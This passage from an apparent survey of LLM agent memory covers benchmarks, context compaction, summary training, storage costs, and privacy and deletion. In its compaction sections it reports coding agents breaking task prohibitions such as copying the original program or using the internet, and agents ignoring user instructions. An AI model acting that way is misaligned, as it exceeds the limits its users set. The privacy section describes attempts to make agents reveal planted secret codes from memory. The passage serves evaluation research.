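Some tasks barely need a memory. In *MemAudit* (2026), agents help simulated users who each have a hidden set of facts and preferences, and the researchers then try to reconstruct that set from the agent's memory. Agents completed nearly all the tasks even without a memory, but the researchers recovered only about 60% of the hidden information from the memories, and less when they could see only the top search results.

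### Checking each stage

HaluMem tests extraction, updating and answering separately. It has 20 simulated users, about 15,000 reference memories and 3,467 questions. After each session, the test asks the memory system what it has just stored, and GPT-4o compares this with the reference memories. These are the results for histories of about 160,000 tokens per user:

| System | Reference memories extracted | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
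|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Zep | not measurable | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Mem0 with graph | 43.3% | 24.5% | 54.7% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 35.3% |

Zep and Supermemory had about the same answer accuracy, but Zep made nearly three times as many updates correctly. Much of the damage also didn't show up in answer accuracy when irrelevant dialogue extended each history to a million tokens. The share of reference memories that Mem0 extracted fell 13-fold, to 3.2%, but its share of correct answers fell only by about half, to 28.1%.

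Chen and colleagues attribute most missed updates to extraction, because a system can't update a memory it never stored. This is probably right, but they looked for each update only among the ten most relevant memories that the system returned. Some of the updates they counted as missing may have been stored but ranked below the top ten.

One of HaluMem's measures comes close to testing provenance. In the benchmark's conversations, the assistant sometimes mentions a false detail about the user, who doesn't confirm it, and a memory system should not store it. MemOS left out only 44.9% of these details, while Memobase, which extracted the fewest reference memories, left out 80.8%. A system that stores more will do well on the benchmark's questions and badly on this measure. Some of HaluMem's researchers work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS.

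### MemoryAgentBench and its conflict questions

Many experiments on changed facts use questions from MemoryAgentBench, which Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) introduced in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. The benchmark gives an agent long texts piece by piece and tests four abilities: finding a passage, learning a task from examples, understanding a long text as a whole, and "selective forgetting" (replacing old facts with new ones).

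To test selective forgetting, Hu and colleagues took pairs of statements from an older dataset, each made up of a true fact and an invented replacement. They put the statements in numbered lists of up to 262,000 tokens, with the replacement always after the original, and told the model that higher numbers were newer. Half the questions require one fact, and the other half require a chain of several.

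Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, tested how many questions this rule alone could answer. They wrote a program, without an LLM, that reads the statements using 35 fixed patterns and keeps only the newest value of each fact. To answer a question, it follows up to six links between facts. It answered 80.25% of the 800 questions correctly (94.0% of those that need one fact and 66.5% of those that need a chain of facts). On the three lists they hadn't used to develop the program, it scored 74.5%.

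For 67 of the program's 158 failures, the benchmark's official answer depends on a statement that a later one replaced. One list gives India's capital first as New Delhi and later as Grosseto. The official answer to a question that leads to India's capital is New Delhi, so a system that follows the instructions is marked wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp don't call these official answers errors, because the classification depends on how their program reads the lists. Most of the other failures were probably the program's own mistakes.

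These 67 questions distort comparisons between systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 84.7% of the questions that the program could answer but only 10.4% of the 67. The 67 account for 8% of the benchmark's conflict questions and 30% of Gemini's errors. Sixty of them need a chain of facts, and 34 of those come from the longest list, where they make up a third of the chain questions. Low scores on chain questions from the longest list are therefore weak evidence that a system can't forget.

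High scores don't show much about corrections either. The program throws away every replaced value and loses points for this only on the 67 questions whose official answers go against the rule. A memory could score just as well without recording when or why a value changed.

### Benchmarks that compaction barely affects

Question-answering tests at least examine the memory. Many benchmarks for agents score only the finished work. Salle and colleagues studied how compaction affects such scores, using one open-source program for running coding agents, OpenCode, and three benchmarks with very long tasks:

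- In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce the results of a machine learning paper. They used 3 papers.
- In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program that it can run but whose code it can't see. They used 2 programs.
- In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model to do better on a test. They used 2 models and 3 tests.

The first experiment varied how full the context could get before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, even though GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest.

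GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse on PaperBench with early compaction, scoring 0.38 when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or above. Its ProgramBench scores stayed flat, and the PostTrainBench results were too variable to interpret for any model. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely filled enough of its context to trigger compaction.

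They then compared five methods at the lowest threshold. None clearly beat the standard one, in which the agent's own model summarizes its work:

| Change to the standard method | Effect on PaperBench scores |
|---|---|
| Also clear old tool outputs | Little change |
| Also save the full history to a file | Little change for Opus and GPT-5.4; GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to 0.24 |
| Remove earlier reasoning before summarizing | GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43; no drop for the other two |
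| Have Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | GPT-5.3-Codex lost 0.20, ending at 0.18, and GPT-5.4 lost 0.16, ending at 0.43; no clear drop for Opus |

Ordinary compaction lost rules of the task, although judging by these scores it does newer models almost no harm. Under ProgramBench's three rules, the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. On average, 0.92 of these rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the summarizer was prompted to include constraints that should persist. An LLM judge counted the missing rules. When one of the researchers checked 110 summaries, most disagreements were over rules that the judge had wrongly counted as present, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

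Repeated compaction probably doesn't explain the whole rise. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Opus. GPT-5.3-Codex also compacted far more often at low thresholds, so a disproportionate share of the later summaries must have come from the model that was worst at keeping rules.

Salle and colleagues' explanation is that these benchmarks are "compaction-friendly". The goal never changes, and the agent's work stays on disk, so after compaction it can reread its files and continue. But the rules appear only in the first message, so if a summary omits them, the agent can't recover them from its files. The same difference would explain why, among 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions, compaction lost working instructions and prohibitions about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A second LLM judge found more losses overall (24.5% against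 19%) but a similar pattern.

It is less clear whether agents broke the rules because the summaries had lost them. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary had left it out and in 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 lost constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 that the summaries had kept (19%). Both differences could be due to chance. Opus usually broke rules before its first compaction, so lost rules can't explain most of its violations.

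Scoring every run that broke a rule as zero made the decline visible. Scores were then 0.03 below the task average in runs without compaction and 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more compactions. But runs with more compactions are also longer, so the agent has more time to break a rule. The experiment covers only 11 tasks, with two runs of each per setting, so it could have missed moderate effects on the ordinary scores.

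### Restoring what was deleted

An agent may still finish its task after compaction but need more lookups to do so. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Liu, 2026) gave agents planning tasks with a limit of 24 turns and shortened their context fivefold by dropping older turns. GPT-5.5 completed 80% of the tasks with its full context and 85% with the shortened one, a difference that could be due to chance. But its average number of lookup calls rose from 21.0 to 63.9.

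Liu then restored the dropped information, and about half of the extra lookups across the experiment disappeared. This is strong evidence that the missing information caused that half. The rest must have had another cause, or the restored text still lacked something. The result also depends on the environment, since the same compression caused no surge in lookups in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent can look around again.

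*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) applies the method to skills, the written procedures that some agents store and revise. After a model had rewritten each skill 30 times, agents using the skills passed fewer tasks. The model first dropped content it wouldn't have written without being told. To test whether this loss caused the decline, the researchers restored the original items after deleting any distorted remains, so that the skill wouldn't contradict itself. This recovered much of the lost pass rate.

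Restoration tests need a control, because adding text to an agent's context can help regardless of what the text says. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), giving a fresh observation to agents that had been working from outdated ones raised their success rate by 13.9 percentage points over 65 tasks. The same refresh with the content removed raised it by 10.8 points, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues' test of a compactor passes this check, since adding an irrelevant record helped far less than restoring the lost one.

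Researchers can also run the test in reverse, by deleting something from a memory that works. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) studies agents that explore a simulated world for 30 hours and write down what they learn. One agent had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produces new building blocks. When researchers erased every mention of this from its memory files, it built an average of two towers instead of six. Its scores on three other goals didn't change, so the drop wasn't due to general confusion.

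*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tests a whole memory in this way. It copies a run just after the agent's context has been replaced, then continues each copy from the same point with a different memory. On average, success was 14.1 points lower with a blank memory than with the intact one, and 11.5 points lower with a memory from a different task. The agents were clearly using their memory, but this version of the test can't show which part they needed.

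### Comparing the tests

Supplying perfect evidence is the most direct way to separate the three kinds of failure. Let a₁ be a model's accuracy when it receives the relevant passages of the original record, a₂ its accuracy when it receives those passages as the memory stored them, and a₃ its accuracy when the system also has to find them. Then

1 − a₃ = (1 − a₁) + (a₁ − a₂) + (a₂ − a₃).

The three terms on the right estimate the errors from use, writing and retrieval. In the BabyAI experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the error from use was 54 percentage points and the error from writing was 9 to 19, depending on the memory system. The model got more than half the questions wrong even with the original text, and in an ordinary score all of those errors would have counted as memory errors.

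*Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) reports a much smaller check on 24 LongMemEval questions. Giving the model priority access to the relevant evidence in its store corrected none of its answers. Giving it priority access to the evidence in the full history corrected two, which are the only errors that this check can trace to writing to the store.

Each design answers a different question:

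| Test | What the researcher changes | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store swap, as in An's experiment | The stored form | How much the form affects answers | The search may suit one form better |
| Perfect evidence | How the model gets the evidence | Whether errors come from writing, retrieval or use | Someone has to know which passages matter |
| Restoration | Lost content, put back | Whether the loss changed behavior | Any added text may help |
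| Deletion | Content, taken out | Whether behavior depends on it | Real compression might not remove it |
| Matched wording, as in LAPSE's pairs | One feature of the original text | Whether that feature survives and affects decisions | Invented pairs may not resemble real records |

*MEMAUDIT* (2026), a different paper from *MemAudit*, isolates writing in another way. It calculates the best store a system could have built from a set of candidate memories within a fixed budget, then scores the actual store against it before any search. This requires a list of what future questions will require and so has the same limit as every benchmark, which is that a property missing from the list can disappear without affecting the score.

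A test of stored instructions can record what the search returns as well as what the agent does. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) loads five memory systems with a withdrawn policy and its replacement. It measures how often each system returns the old policy and how often the agent acts on it. If the clinic's manager lifted the order in April, these measurements would show whether the store still returned it or the agent ignored the change.

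A test that stops too early can miss a loss. *When Retrieval Fails Before It Begins* (2026) warns that a system short of space may delete a record because it doesn't resemble the current question, even though the answer depends on it indirectly. Colaco and Lahjouji found no difference between summarizing the record and searching the original when they tested recall only once. After repeated compaction, the agent that could search the original recalled about 95% of the facts, while the one that relied on summaries recalled 33% to 56%.

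### Properties without a good test

Benchmarks cover exact facts and current values fairly well. Constraints now have good tests too, at least for compaction during a single task. The coverage of other properties has large gaps:

- **Source and certainty.** LoCoMo and LongMemEval have no questions about who made a claim or how sure they were. The experiments that do measure this are small or use constructed cases.
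- **Reasons for corrections.** Islam and colleagues ask what a value used to be, but the usual questions about changed facts don't ask why it changed. A memory could lose the technician's report about the sensor and still get full marks for the temperature.
- **Causes.** AMA-Bench asks causal questions, but its experiment on writing doesn't report them separately.
- **How long a fact will last.** LAPSE shows that memories lose the grammatical cue, but not that agents make more mistakes as a result.
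- **Open conflicts.** TANGLE tests what memory systems keep on one track and what models do with complete memories on another, so it never follows a conflict from the record through to a decision.
- **Rejected options.** No benchmark seems to test whether a memory keeps them, or the reasons for rejecting them.

The tests that exist often measure whether a model can answer questions from memory, not whether an agent can use that memory to complete a task. Islam and colleagues call this the main gap in their own evaluation, in which a model answered questions from the memory but no agent used it to fix a bug or deploy a service.

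## Which designs keep more, and what do they cost?

When no test covers a kind of information, such as the reason for rejecting an option, the safest design keeps the original record so that nobody has to predict what will matter. It uses shorter text only to find the right passage, as in the experiments by Lewis and by Wu and colleagues.

An's mixed store of chunks and facts scored about as well as chunks alone. Kfir and Kfir cite another test, in which An planted four facts in each of 50 conversations. GPT-4o mini recalled 14.0% of the facts exactly from a rolling summary, 89.5% from searchable original text, and 93.0% from extracted facts with supporting quotations. In An's example, the summary kept an instruction to "use type hints" in code but dropped "everywhere". A short entry can evidently preserve such details if it quotes the record.

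Keeping the original text means no property is lost when the record is written, but the text still has to reach the model and influence it. The manager's order is safer on a separate list of constraints. Authority labels and typed memory can limit what a claim permits the agent to do, and a graph with two timelines can help find what the agent believed on a given date.

### Merging memories after a check

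A store that keeps everything accumulates repetition. *MemRefine* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) shrinks an existing store to a fixed size. It repeatedly takes the two most similar entries it hasn't yet compared and uses an LLM to decide whether to delete one, merge them or keep both. It stops when the store is small enough or no pairs remain.

They tested it on LoCoMo with Mem0 and with a version of A-MEM, which stores linked notes. The scores are F1, here measuring how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one:

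| Share of the store kept | A-MEM | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40.1 | 28.3 |
| 70% | 40.1 | 28.9 |
| 50% | 39.0 | 27.6 |
| 30% | 36.3 | 25.1 |

Removing half of each store had little effect on the scores. With conversations ten times as long, cutting the A-MEM store to 30% lowered F1 by about a fifth. Fixed rules based on similarity or position in the graph did much worse than the LLM when space was limited.

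But LoCoMo hardly tests certainty or authority, and MemRefine's prompt does little to preserve them. The prompt lists names, dates, preferences, plans and similar facts as worth keeping, and favors deletion when two entries "only differ in wording". An LLM following it could treat "fridge A is at 4 °C" and "I think fridge A is at 4 °C, but I haven't checked" as duplicates. It could also merge the nurse's and technician's reports into one entry, which would hide that there were two sources.

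Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, use a stricter check. Before merging a group of memories, the system requires all of the following:

- At least two of three LLM prompts must find that the merged text loses nothing. One prompt looks for missing facts, one for future questions that the text could no longer answer, and one for omissions and contradictions.
- The merged text must cover enough of the original content for a search to find it.
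- The merged text must be at most 90% as long as the originals.

If one of the memories has often helped to answer questions, all three prompts must agree. An audit with other models found lost facts in none of 100 checked merges and in 18 of 100 unchecked ones. The true loss rate for checked merges could still be as high as 2.95%, because a system with that rate would show no losses in 100 merges about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.0295)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

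The checked merges shrank the active store by only 1.42%. Unchecked merging and deletion shrank it by 7.15%, but the audit found losses in 385 of 615 operations. These figures are compatible with MemRefine's because MemRefine deletes greetings and other filler, which MEMOIR's merges don't target, and Kim and colleagues measured answers to benchmark questions instead of auditing every change.

MEMOIR also archives the originals, so it can undo a bad merge, but its total storage doesn't shrink. The merged entry takes the latest timestamp in the group. If the system merged the nurse's estimate of 2 March with the technician's finding, the new entry would be dated 9 March, and the earlier date would remain only in the archive unless the merged text mentioned it.

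### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

A system can find out what an agent needs during a task by letting it continue for a while with its full context. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this while a second process writes the summary. Because the agent hasn't seen the summary, its next steps provide an independent test of it. A judge model checks whether the summary supports the same plan and contains the facts and constraints that those steps use. If not, the system repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

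This is meant to catch failures such as a summary changing the scope of an instruction. In one coding task, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. The instruction in the summary was to remove the function "from everywhere", and the agent broke the program.

Slipstream raised accuracy by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction across two open models, two benchmarks and three compaction thresholds. It also shortened running times by 11.3% to 39.7%, because the agent didn't have to wait for the summary. In one coding set-up, summarizing while the agent kept working, but without Slipstream's check, saved nearly as much time but barely changed accuracy, so the accuracy gain came from the check.

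The test covers only the few steps the agent takes while the summary is being written, an average of 2.1 when browsing and 3.7 when coding. Chen and colleagues found that most visible errors appeared that soon, and in coding tasks 88% of first errors appeared within three steps. But the manager's order matters only when a delivery arrives three weeks later, so a summary without it would pass if nothing in the next few steps involved the stock. The method also doesn't suit consolidation between tasks, when there are no next steps to observe.

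### Training agents to write useful summaries

Developers can also train the model that writes the summaries. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning. An agent works on a coding task, summarizes its context when space runs out, and continues. If the final result is correct, training reinforces both its actions and its summaries.

Li and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to work with compacted contexts and also trained the summaries it writes. Its score rose from 59.8% to 66.4% on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, and from 21.3% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. When they trained the agent with compaction but did not train the summaries, it scored 64.5% and 21.7%. Most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified therefore came from learning to work with compacted contexts, while most of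 the gain on Terminal-Bench came from training the summaries.

A reward for finishing the task gives the model no direct reason to preserve anything that the task doesn't test. In simplified form, training changes the model in the direction

E[(R − b) ∇ log π(m)],

where m is the summary, R the reward for the run, b the expected reward and π(m) the model's probability of writing that summary. If leaving out the manager's order doesn't change R, this signal can't teach the model to include it. The order might still survive because the model has learned to write fuller summaries, and Li and colleagues' trained summaries did become longer and more detailed. But it would survive by accident.

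Their analysis of summary quality offers a little evidence on this. Claude Opus 5 scored summaries from 0 to 5, comparing CompactionRL with an agent trained on the same kind of task without compaction:

| What the summary should preserve | Trained without compaction | CompactionRL |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and constraints | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Current state of the work | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| Failures, diagnoses and rejected approaches | 3.38 | 3.48 |
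| Correct next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 |

Requirements improved the most, perhaps because missing one can make the final result wrong. The history of failures improved the least. Forgetting a failed approach may only waste time if the agent eventually finds one that works. The comparison covers just 79 tasks, and the average improvement of 0.22 points had a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.42, so the differences between rows could easily be noise. The task could also test these requirements, unlike a side constraint that leaves the result unchanged.

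A second training signal covers more. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, reward summaries that leave the agent's behavior unchanged. After each compaction, they compare the agent's probabilities for each next token when it has the summary with its probabilities when it has the original history. The difference is

D = Σ KL(π(· | summary, s) ‖ π(· | history, s)),

where s is everything since the compaction and the sum runs over the tokens in the agent's later actions. Training lowers D in two ways, by rewarding summaries that cause less difference and by teaching the agent to act after compaction as it would have with the full history.

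With Qwen3.5-4B, RECAP scored 62.8% on a web research benchmark and 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% and 46.8% for training on task success alone. Rewarding the summaries without the other half of the method gave 56.7% and 47.9%, so better summaries by themselves explain little of the gain.

This signal can protect a constraint that the task's tests don't check. If an agent with the full history would leave a file alone because the user asked it to, a summary that leads it to edit the file increases D. But if the agent would have ignored the instruction anyway, as gpt-oss often did in ConPact even with its full history, keeping the instruction in the summary doesn't lower D. D also covers only actions up to the next compaction, so it doesn't protect an instruction that affects nothing until later.

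### Storing a model's internal cache

An agent can store what the model computed while reading a session instead of shortening the session. As a model reads, its attention layers compute lists of numbers called keys and values for each token, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. Kfir and Kfir's design, KV-LTM, saves these keys and values, known as the KV cache, for every session alongside the original text. To answer a question, the system loads each session's cache, adds the question, and gets a short answer with evidence. It then combines the answers.

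Apart from rounding differences, reusing a session's saved cache gives the same result as having the model reread the session, provided the model, instructions and token positions are unchanged. Doubts, sources, order and prohibitions all remain available. But the model reads each session separately, so it wouldn't see the nurse's message of 2 March beside the technician's of 9 March unless a later step brought their text together. The cache saves computation, but the system must still keep the text, because the cache stops working if the developer changes the model and must then be rebuilt from the text.

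The cache takes up a great deal of space. For a common type of model, its size is

bytes per token = 2 × L × H × d × b,

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key–value heads per layer, d the length of each list and b the bytes per number. The factor of 2 covers keys and values. A model with 32 layers, 8 heads, lists of 128 numbers and 2 bytes per number needs 131,072 bytes per token, compared with about 4.5 for the text.

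Kfir and Kfir estimate that 30,000 tokens a day would produce 0.34 to 3.6 terabytes of cache per user per year for most of the models they consider, compared with 49 megabytes of text. Checking every session from that year would require loading all of that cache for a single question. Their design therefore limits how much cache it keeps and uses only text for the rest. They haven't tested how well it answers questions.

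### Costs for one workload

The cost of ordinary stores depends on how often the agent consults them. The following comparison uses the same 30,000 tokens a day and these assumptions:

- The agent searches its memory 20 times a day.
- The verbatim store keeps all the text in chunks of about 130 tokens, without overlap, and uses no LLM for writing.
- The extractor processes 500 tokens of new text at a time. With instructions and existing memories, it reads 800 tokens and writes 150, which matches the figures Anand and colleagues give for a typical extraction system. No facts are later merged or deleted.
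- Each search returns 15 items, totaling about 2,000 tokens of chunks or 1,000 tokens of facts, close to the ratio in An's experiment.
- The mixed store searches the facts and returns 2,000 tokens of original text.
- The same model does all the work, and writing a token costs five times as much as reading one.

| Tokens per day | Verbatim | Extracted | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor reads | 0 | 48,000 | 48,000 |
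| Extractor writes | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Store grows by | 30,000 | 9,000 | 39,000 |
| Agent reads from memory | 40,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Processing cost, in tokens read | 40,000 | 113,000 | 133,000 |

In the last row, each token the extractor writes counts as five. The row leaves out the costs of storage, embeddings, the questions and the answers, none of which should change the ranking much. After a year, the stores contain about 11.0, 3.3 and 14.2 million tokens, respectively.

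Extraction saves 1,000 tokens per search but uses the equivalent of 93,000 tokens a day, so it costs less than verbatim storage only above 93 searches a day. If a model at a tenth of the price does the extraction, the threshold falls to about nine. The mixed store always costs more than the verbatim one here, so its index is worth adding only if it improves searches or provides useful labels.

Saving storage space is a weak reason to discard the text. An embedding of 1,536 numbers takes 6,144 bytes at 4 bytes per number, about ten times as much as the text of a 130-token chunk. By the end of the year, an agent that reread everything would need about 11 million tokens to answer a single question, as many as the agent with the verbatim store reads from memory in nine months.

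### Distraction and old transcripts

A larger store can also make the right entry harder to find. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) warns that unlimited growth adds noise, slows retrieval and lets outdated information interfere. MemRefine provides some evidence of this, since removing entries from the A-MEM store tended to improve answers about single facts and time. On LongMemEval-S, halving that store raised the number of correct answers from 35 to 37 out of 60, a difference that could be due to chance.

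This is mainly an argument for searching and reading less. A system can remove an entry from its active index and keep the original in an archive, as MEMOIR does.

Old transcripts may also add little when an agent has better sources. Nori's developers report that their coding agent gained nothing from searching past transcripts where code and documentation were available. This is a vendor's finding, and it may not apply to projects with poor documentation. Hugging Face's *Give Your Coding Agents a Memory You Own*, which presents a tool for searching past sessions, argues instead that transcripts are useful because they record why code changed, but that agents need indexing, ranking and exact provenance to use them. Both could be right, since the current code usually shows what a program does but often doesn't show why someone rejected another approach.

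### Privacy and deletion

A memory can't leak text it no longer contains. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random codes in 500 LongMemEval histories and then tried to make an agent reveal them. With the original user messages in memory, Gemma 3 12B revealed 73% of the codes and GPT-4o mini revealed 70%. When the memory held only key facts, these rates fell to 29% and 28%, while the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only about 5 percentage points.

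Compression protects private information by losing exact values, which would harm an agent that needed them. A summary that drops a secret code could just as easily drop a vaccine batch number. The protection is also much weaker when a paraphrase is enough to reveal the information. In a stricter test, Gemma recalled 44% of the facts that could be paraphrased when its memory held the original messages and 43% when it held key facts, so someone's diagnosis would probably survive compression too.

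Summaries also make deletion harder. On 50 histories, the researchers deleted the codes from the original messages but not from the summaries of key facts. The codes were still recoverable from the summaries in 21% of cases with Gemma and 22% with GPT-4o mini, about the same as with no deletion. Rewriting the affected summaries from the cleaned text, deleting them, and replacing the code with a redaction mark each reduced this to zero.

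The experiment tested only what the agent would reveal. The agent reads text, not vectors, so the test didn't measure what remains in embeddings. Someone with direct access to the database might be able to recover deleted text from an old embedding, as Morris and colleagues did with short passages. A thorough deletion would therefore also have to remove the embeddings, saved KV caches and archived originals.

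To find all these copies, the system needs a link from each one to the record it came from. If the clinic deletes a message but the agent's memory doesn't record which facts and summaries were based on it, the agent could keep using the deleted information.
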